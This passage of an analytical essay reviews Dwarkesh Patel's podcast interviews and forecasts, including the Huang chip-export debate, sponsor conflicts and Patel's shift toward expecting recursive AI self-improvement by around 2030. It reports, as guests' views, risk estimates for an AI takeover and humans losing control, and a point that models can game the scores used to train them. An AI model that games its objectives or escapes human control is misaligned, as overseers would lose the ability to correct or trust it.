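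Huang's better argument was that if Nvidia leaves, Chinese developers will build their models for Huawei's chips, and Huawei's hardware will spread with those models through Asia, Africa and the Middle East. He said the United States had already lost its telecommunications industry this way because of its own policy. Patel doubted that the lock-in is so strong. He pointed out that Anthropic runs its models on three kinds of chip, and that selling Teslas and iPhones in China didn't stop Chinese rivals from doing well. Huang answered that people can change cars from one day to the next, but most don't want to spend the time and effort it takes to replace a computing platform.

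Patel then asked how Nvidia could win in China by having better chips if China would do just as well without them. Huang saw no contradiction, since people who can't get the better product take what is available. That explains why Chinese companies would buy from Huawei, but not whether they would get as much done. When Patel said that better chips mean more computing power and so better models, Huang first replied that Nvidia's chips were better because they are easier to program, then added, "And of course we're going to send them compute. So what?"

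That comes close to granting Patel's point, and it leaves the question of whether the extra help to Chinese labs hurts America more than the sales and the developers benefit it. They never got far with that question. Patel kept asking Huang to acknowledge the harm, while Huang kept bringing up the harm of giving up the market and called Patel's position extreme and "childish". Huang seems to have been answering a claim that selling any chips at all would be disastrous, but Patel had said only that each additional chip helps the labs. Patel's comparison with enriched uranium didn't help, because it let Huang argue about the analogy, and China can make its own chips.

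Patel thanked Huang for "walking around the circles with me". A listener commenting under the episode suggested that Patel should have asked Huang plainly whether he thought selling chips to China wouldn't speed up its AI work at all. Huang would then have had to say yes or give way. The commenter admitted that this is hard to do in the moment. Others blamed Huang, whom they found evasive and quick to attack. Another thought Patel was right only if the next few years are critical, and that Huang would be right over decades. This difference in time frame is probably the real disagreement. Patel did raise it, but Huang immediately replied that if these years are critical, the world's models had better run on American technology.

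### The guests of late 2026

In August, Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis and is not related to Dwarkesh, said that Anthropic and OpenAI were on course to control most of the world's usable computing power within a few years. China gets less than 10% of new computing power, according to the episode's headings, but its labs need less, so each side of the Huang argument could cite one of these points.

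On 11 September Patel brought together three researchers he described as friends: John Schulman of Thinking Machines, a co-founder of OpenAI; Beren Millidge of Zyphra; and Charlie O'Neill of Baseten. He chose people from fairly open companies because they could speak on the record. He first asked what the technical reason would be if there were no superintelligence by 2036, a version of a question he had put to Sutskever and Amodei in 2023. Schulman described a cycle in which each new model amazes people and then starts to feel dumb after a month, and said the cycle might repeat more often than anyone expects.

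Noam Brown, who works on teams of AI agents at OpenAI, was a guest six days later. OpenAI had just solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, using 10,000 agents that produced 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. In *Noam Brown*, Patel (2026) calculated that one person thinking full time would need about 4,000 years to do as much thinking. He also asked how anyone would know that the models are aligned before AI takes over AI research.

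Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined OpenAI's board, appeared on 16 November, speaking as a private citizen. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's warning that, without a slowdown, there is a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year. Christiano had given a 15% chance by 2030 when he was on the show three years earlier. He now put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year nearer to 10% than 1%, and wanted the labs to pause work on better algorithms until they could protect their models from theft.

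In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) recommended listening to the whole episode and said that it gave Christiano more of a chance than guests usually get to explain his perspective and deliver an urgent message. Patel did raise some contrary evidence, including slowing revenue growth while AI progress had reportedly doubled.

The 27 November episode brought together Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind. Patel (2026) says in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that he had expected a debate, but the two agreed on much more than he thought they would. Kokotajlo gives a more than 50% chance, and Erdil around 20%, to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. When Patel introduced Kokotajlo as believing that AI will probably kill everyone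 within a few years, Kokotajlo corrected him. He said that humans will probably lose control by then unless the companies slow down substantially, but that this isn't the same as everyone being dead.

They also disagreed about how reassuring it is that current AIs mostly seem nice. But both thought that if superintelligence will require a global treaty, the United States should stop antagonising China. Huang had said something similar in the spring, though he also saw it as a reason to sell chips.

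### Independence

Doubts about Patel's independence begin with his sponsors. Two of them, Google and xAI, build the models he discusses, and several others sell to companies that do. Musk was a guest in February 2026 and xAI's Grok Bot was a sponsor by August, though nothing suggests one led to the other. The episode with Nvidia's Jensen Huang carried an advertisement for Crusoe, whose cloud runs on Nvidia's chips.

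Patel is also an angel investor in the chipmaker MatX. The notes to both of Pope's lectures disclose this, the first next to high praise for Pope. The notes to the Huang episode don't, although Patel questioned Huang at length about Nvidia's competitors. He had also told Bricken and Douglas that he put the advertising money from the Zuckerberg episode straight into Nvidia. It is unclear whether he still had those shares when he met Huang. The two holdings would have given him conflicting interests, so it is hard to say which way they might have biased him, but listeners should have known about both.

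Friendship is harder to disclose. In the same conversation with the two Anthropic researchers, Patel said the world was fairly lucky in the people running the AI labs, and that this made him sceptical of nationalising the labs. He may be right, but he said it to employees of one lab who were also his friends and advisers.

The interviews themselves, however, show little sign of caution. Patel pressed Huang for 37 minutes on Nvidia's sales to China and, earlier in the episode, on whether its biggest customers could do without its software. In the post about scouts, he says his friends at the labs obviously wouldn't tell him how well their newest training methods work. He values Andrej Karpathy as a guest partly because Karpathy has no vested interest in any company. Patel doesn't need the lab chiefs to draw an audience, since Paine and Reich do better by his own ranking, although Zuckerberg's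 episode was the first to bring in enough advertising to hire staff.

Sponsors and friends, then, don't seem to soften his questions much. They could more easily affect which questions he thinks of, because the people who help him prepare mostly work in the AI industry and share many of its assumptions. The scouts in history, economics and biology might offset that influence.

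## Patel's essays on AI and the changing forecast, 2023–2026

Patel's essays are a better guide to his own forecasts than his interview questions, because he likes to argue against whoever he is interviewing. In 2025 he pressed Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, founders of the automation startup Mechanize (in which he had invested), on why AI would need decades to take over remote work when it had come so far in two years. Weeks later he published an essay on why he didn't think AGI was close.

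### Two essays from 2023

The Dwarkesh Podcast site lists only five essays for 2023 and 2024, on subjects including Robert Caro's biography of Lyndon Johnson and a visit to China. Two were about AI.

"Contra Marc Andreessen on AI", dated 13 June 2023, responds to the venture capitalist's recent argument that fearing AI might kill us is a category error, because AI is software that people build, own and control. Patel called it "obviously false" that people completely control any system they build, and thought a hacker like Andreessen should know that. Two months earlier, he had spent four hours telling Yudkowsky that doom was unlikely. The two positions are compatible, since he doubted that AI would kill everyone but didn't think its builders' good intentions ruled that out.

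"Will scaling work?", from 26 December 2023, is a debate between an imaginary believer and sceptic. The sceptic worries mainly that the labs are running out of good text to train on, and that the usual benchmarks mostly test memory. The believer argues that models have improved regularly as they have grown, and that bigger brains seem to have brought much of the gain in intelligence during primate evolution. Patel gave a 70% chance that scaling, with better algorithms and hardware, would produce AGI by 2040, and a 30% chance that the sceptic was right about language models altogether.

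### Continual learning

Between January and early June 2025, Patel published four essays, all about AI. The last, "Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner", is first in the list of top posts on his site. It is about continual learning, the ability to keep improving from experience on the job, as a human employee does.

Patel says he wrote the essay on a whim one afternoon, to work out why the scripts he had built on language models hadn't helped his business. The scripts tidied transcripts, picked out clips and drafted essays with him. These short text tasks should suit a language model, but he rated the results at about five out of ten. He was more bothered that the results didn't improve. A new human editor may start no better, but after six months will know what the audience likes and which mistakes to avoid, while a model starts every session from the same point. Patel could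 rewrite the model's instructions, but he compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one mistake and giving the next pupil a page of written instructions.

The argument is about the lack of improvement, not the starting level, so it holds even though a few scripts at one small company are weak evidence and a better programmer might have got seven out of ten.

Patel then said he would take an even bet on 2028 for an AI that could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing invoices, and on 2032 for one that could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. These forecasts were sceptical only by San Francisco standards. He also expected a sudden jump in ability once models could learn this way, because copies working across the economy could pool what they learned. The result might amount to superintelligence even without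 another breakthrough in AI research.

In Limitless' *Dwarkesh Patel*, a July 2025 interview, Patel said that the computing power used for training couldn't keep growing fourfold a year, because the energy for it would run out by 2028, or 2030 at the latest. This gave him a reason to think the next few years mattered most.

### The case for writing more

Late in 2025 Patel announced that he wanted essays to be "a first class citizen" of his work, partly because interviews frustrated him. After a week or more of research and hours of conversation, he would ask himself what he had learned. If it wasn't much, he doubted the audience had learned much either. Some of the questions he cares about require knowledge of several fields and hours or days of calculation, so nobody can answer them on the spot. Historians and social scientists often wouldn't speculate about what their work implied for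 a civilisation of AIs, but he could read their books and speculate himself.

Patel also thought essays would improve the interviews, since a guest reveals more when the host has his own views. He compared this to Roger Federer, whose skill nobody would see if he only hit balls against a wall. AI companies were also becoming more secretive, so he knew of nobody else of Karpathy's rank who was free to talk.

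The continual-learning essay had encouraged Patel. After it came out, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind both called continual learning a major bottleneck, and Patel believed he had identified part of what Sutskever's new company was working on. He didn't claim that any of them had read the essay. He concluded that the labs were only a couple of months ahead of outsiders and had no secret knowledge that would lead a well-informed person to expect AGI in 2027.

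In another essay that December, Patel argued that the labs' own spending was evidence against the shortest forecasts. The labs were paying a supply chain of firms to build practice environments in which models learned to use a web browser or a spreadsheet. He reasoned that this was a waste of money if models would soon learn such skills on their own, and that AGI wasn't imminent if they wouldn't. He expected the labs to announce some form of continual learning in 2026, but thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years.

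### The forecast of November 2026

Within a year he had changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that earlier in the year he would probably have said superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. AI would then progress so much in a single year that superintelligence, meaning AI that matches the best experts in every field, would arrive by 2030, and plausibly in 2027.

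This is a forecast of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the research faster. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion" (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, traces early uses of the term to the 2000s, including a 2008 post on having an AI redesign its own thinking. Good imagined a machine that already surpassed people at everything, including machine design, but in Patel's forecast an AI only has to be very good at AI research to start the process.

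Patel's main estimate is less extreme when compared with the labs' own plans. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision.

### The evidence of acceleration

Patel begins with three figures from inside the labs. The most important comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He reports that METR spent three months "embedded inside Anthropic" and found that progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI itself was probably responsible for most of the speedup.

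"Embedded" overstates METR's access. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes about 11 weeks of interviews and analysis of data provided by the company. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR interviewed roughly 15 employees and didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

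The doubling is also a central estimate within a wide range. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives that range as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. According to Lorica, it runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis, and including other labs' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025.

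Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and invertedpassion's *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (2026) points out that the company stood to gain from appearing to accelerate. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though the companies give it access and free use of their models. Every published range lies above one, so some acceleration is likely, but judging how much of it to credit to AI requires trusting METR's reading of evidence that Anthropic won't release. This fits poorly with Patel's earlier view that the labs have few secrets worth knowing.

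For his second figure, Patel says that the heaviest tenth of users among OpenAI's researchers went from using around $1,000 of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) confirms the later number, with usage valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The earlier one is plausible too, since a sevenfold rise over a summer is a little under three doublings, and usage has recently doubled about once a month, according to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. But the median researcher used only about $600 a day, and OpenAI warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with such measures.

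Patel's last figure is that by August Claude "leads" more than 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic measured this itself, and the figure's meaning depends on what the company counts as leading a piece of work. The direction is the same in all three cases, but only METR tried to measure how much faster the models improved.

### From mathematics to AI research

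Patel says mathematics did more to change his mind. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. By 2025 they could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 they moved on to open research problems and then to Navier–Stokes. He recalls asking Amodei "only two years ago" why models that knew so much had made no discoveries, though the interview was more than three years earlier, in August 2023. Amodei had guessed that the first discoveries would be in biology.

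The philosopher Toby Ord had just published an argument against reading too much into this. Patel quotes him as saying that AI is starting to automate proof, but that there is very little evidence it can ask powerful questions or open up profound new fields. Patel agrees about the facts but draws the opposite conclusion, noting that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do those things.

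Patel goes on to argue that AI research needs the missing abilities less than mathematics does. Without that argument, his reply would be a debating trick, since nobody doubted that one can prove a theorem without founding a field. Mathematicians want understanding, and they care about most conjectures because trying to prove them may lead to new theory. AI labs want a recipe that trains a model more cheaply or makes it smarter, whether or not anyone can explain why it works. He says deep learning has advanced for fifteen years without much new theory. An AI that can only solve well-defined problems would therefore be worth more to a lab than to a mathematics department.

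His example is the transformer, published in 2017. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented it two years earlier. Many researchers had already seen that attention, a method for relating distant parts of a text, made training easier to run in parallel. If Douglas is right, the necessary ideas already existed, and a tireless searcher with a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields might have combined them.

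Perhaps so, but the example has the benefit of hindsight. A great many combinations other than the one that became the transformer would presumably have failed, and finding that out takes more computing power in AI than in mathematics. A computer can check a formal proof with little computation, but testing a new training method requires training a model, and a trick that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. OpenAI lists computing power among the limits that may matter more as others ease.

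### How much faster could it go?

Even an AI that matched the best researchers would have to speed up progress enormously to produce superintelligence within about a year. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked out what METR's doubling implies. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study.

Models improve through more computing power and better methods. If overall progress doubles while computing power grows at the same rate as before, methods have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Finding better methods takes both research work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, research work has to speed up by the square of the speedup in methods, and Cotra allows a range of four to nine times. Researchers also find the easiest ideas first, which raises the speedup needed today to perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff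 informally report a speedup of about twelve times.

Cotra finds this alarming because a tenfold gain in research work is already extraordinary and could compound. By the same calculation, though, ten times the work yields only twice the progress. In answering his critics, Patel said he expects one year to bring as much progress as the six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6. On Cotra's simplest assumptions, six times the old pace would take roughly 70 to 120 times the old amount of research work, without accounting for ideas getting harder to find. Large numbers of AI researchers might supply that work, but it is unclear whether they could make good use of it without far more computing power for experiments.

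Erdil's longer forecast depends on that doubt. In the November debate with Kokotajlo, Patel asked why extreme superintelligence was unlikely to come soon. Erdil said he doubted there would be a "software-only singularity", in which better AIs kept getting more out of fixed computing power and roughly fixed real-world data through many rounds of improvement before progress stalled. He thought the evidence was too weak to give this more than a 10–20% chance over the next three years, and his median date for full automation was 2040.

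Erdil's current forecast of 2040 is only five years earlier than the date of around 2045 he gave Patel in 2025 for automating all remote work. In the same interview, Besiroglu, who was slightly more optimistic, argued that AI had gained a major new ability about once every three years, while computing power grew at a rate the economy couldn't sustain for much longer. He also said that an AI able to finish an unfamiliar video game from the online shop Steam would be a substantial reason to reconsider. Erdil still forecasts 2040 even though he now expects AI to beat any game on Steam in 2027.

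Others thought Patel and people like him had been late to revise their forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many of the forecasts revised after METR's findings should have changed months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their own acceleration all along. Mowshowitz put the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worried that some people were now overreacting.

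### Answering the objections

On 24 November Patel and Max Farrens, his general manager, went through the replies to the essay. A reader called Jim had asked if Patel had a real job in which he used AI every day. Jim said he did, and saw nothing like what the essay described. Patel conceded that current models are worse than people at almost everything, and that well-scoped coding is a small part of an industry that makes up about 1% of the economy. But he argued that narrow skill at AI research would make models better in general. GPT-6 is also narrow, he said, but does nearly everything far better than GPT-3.

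Lambert (2026) had rejected that step a month earlier in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*. Lambert expects models to become superhuman engineers within a few years, which will make experiments much easier to run, but doesn't expect this to make the models dramatically different in nature. Patel's best evidence on the other side is that researchers invented the transformer for translation and developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and both turned out to be useful almost everywhere.

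On X, Cindy Wu made the objection that seems hardest to answer. Before anyone can improve a score, someone has to define one that captures what they want and that a model can't game, and Wu thinks this is most of the work of building AGI. Patel suggested several possible scores, including how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen (already the basis of the first stage of training), how fast it masters a new video game, and whether a model that has read nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity.

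These are good measures of intelligence, but some help researchers more than others. Predicting unseen text is easy to measure and has driven progress for years, but it has also produced models that can't learn on the job. The video-game measure comes much closer to testing what those models lack, but researchers can't learn from a score how to raise it.

Wu also asked where the training data would come from, and Farrens admitted on air that he didn't understand this part. Patel cited his study with Jerry Han, in which they compared data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did. The data had improved mainly through better filtering and better synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers can produce without expertise in any other field, so an AI doing research could presumably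 produce them too.

That holds for the first stage. For later training, invertedpassion describes a $10 billion industry that hires specialists, for instance in cross-border buyouts, to design realistic tasks and decide what counts as success. AI agents are starting to help with that work. But the labs are still buying human expertise one job at a time, which Patel treated in December 2025 as a sign that AGI wasn't near.

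### What became of the 2025 argument

Patel still thinks today's models are less productive because they can't learn. He reminded Jim that he had been arguing this for a year and a half. Using the same example as in 2025, he said GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem, but "it can't be my video editor."

He has changed his mind about what follows from it. In 2025 he thought continual learning had to come before superintelligence, which might then emerge from millions of copies of an AI learning at work. Now he expects AI to automate its own research while it is still a poor employee, and that research to supply the ability to learn continually, whose absence had led him to put his even bet at 2032. Kokotajlo told Patel much the same three days after the reply to Jim, predicting that weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data will "melt away relatively quickly" once AI does all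 the research.

This works only if a poor learner can do AI research. Human researchers learn which ideas deserve an expensive experiment largely from years of failed experiments, which is a form of continual learning. OpenAI found that people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, and that high-level planning made up a minimal share of its agents' output. Patel is betting that an AI's persistence and wide knowledge can substitute for a researcher's experience, as they did in mathematics.
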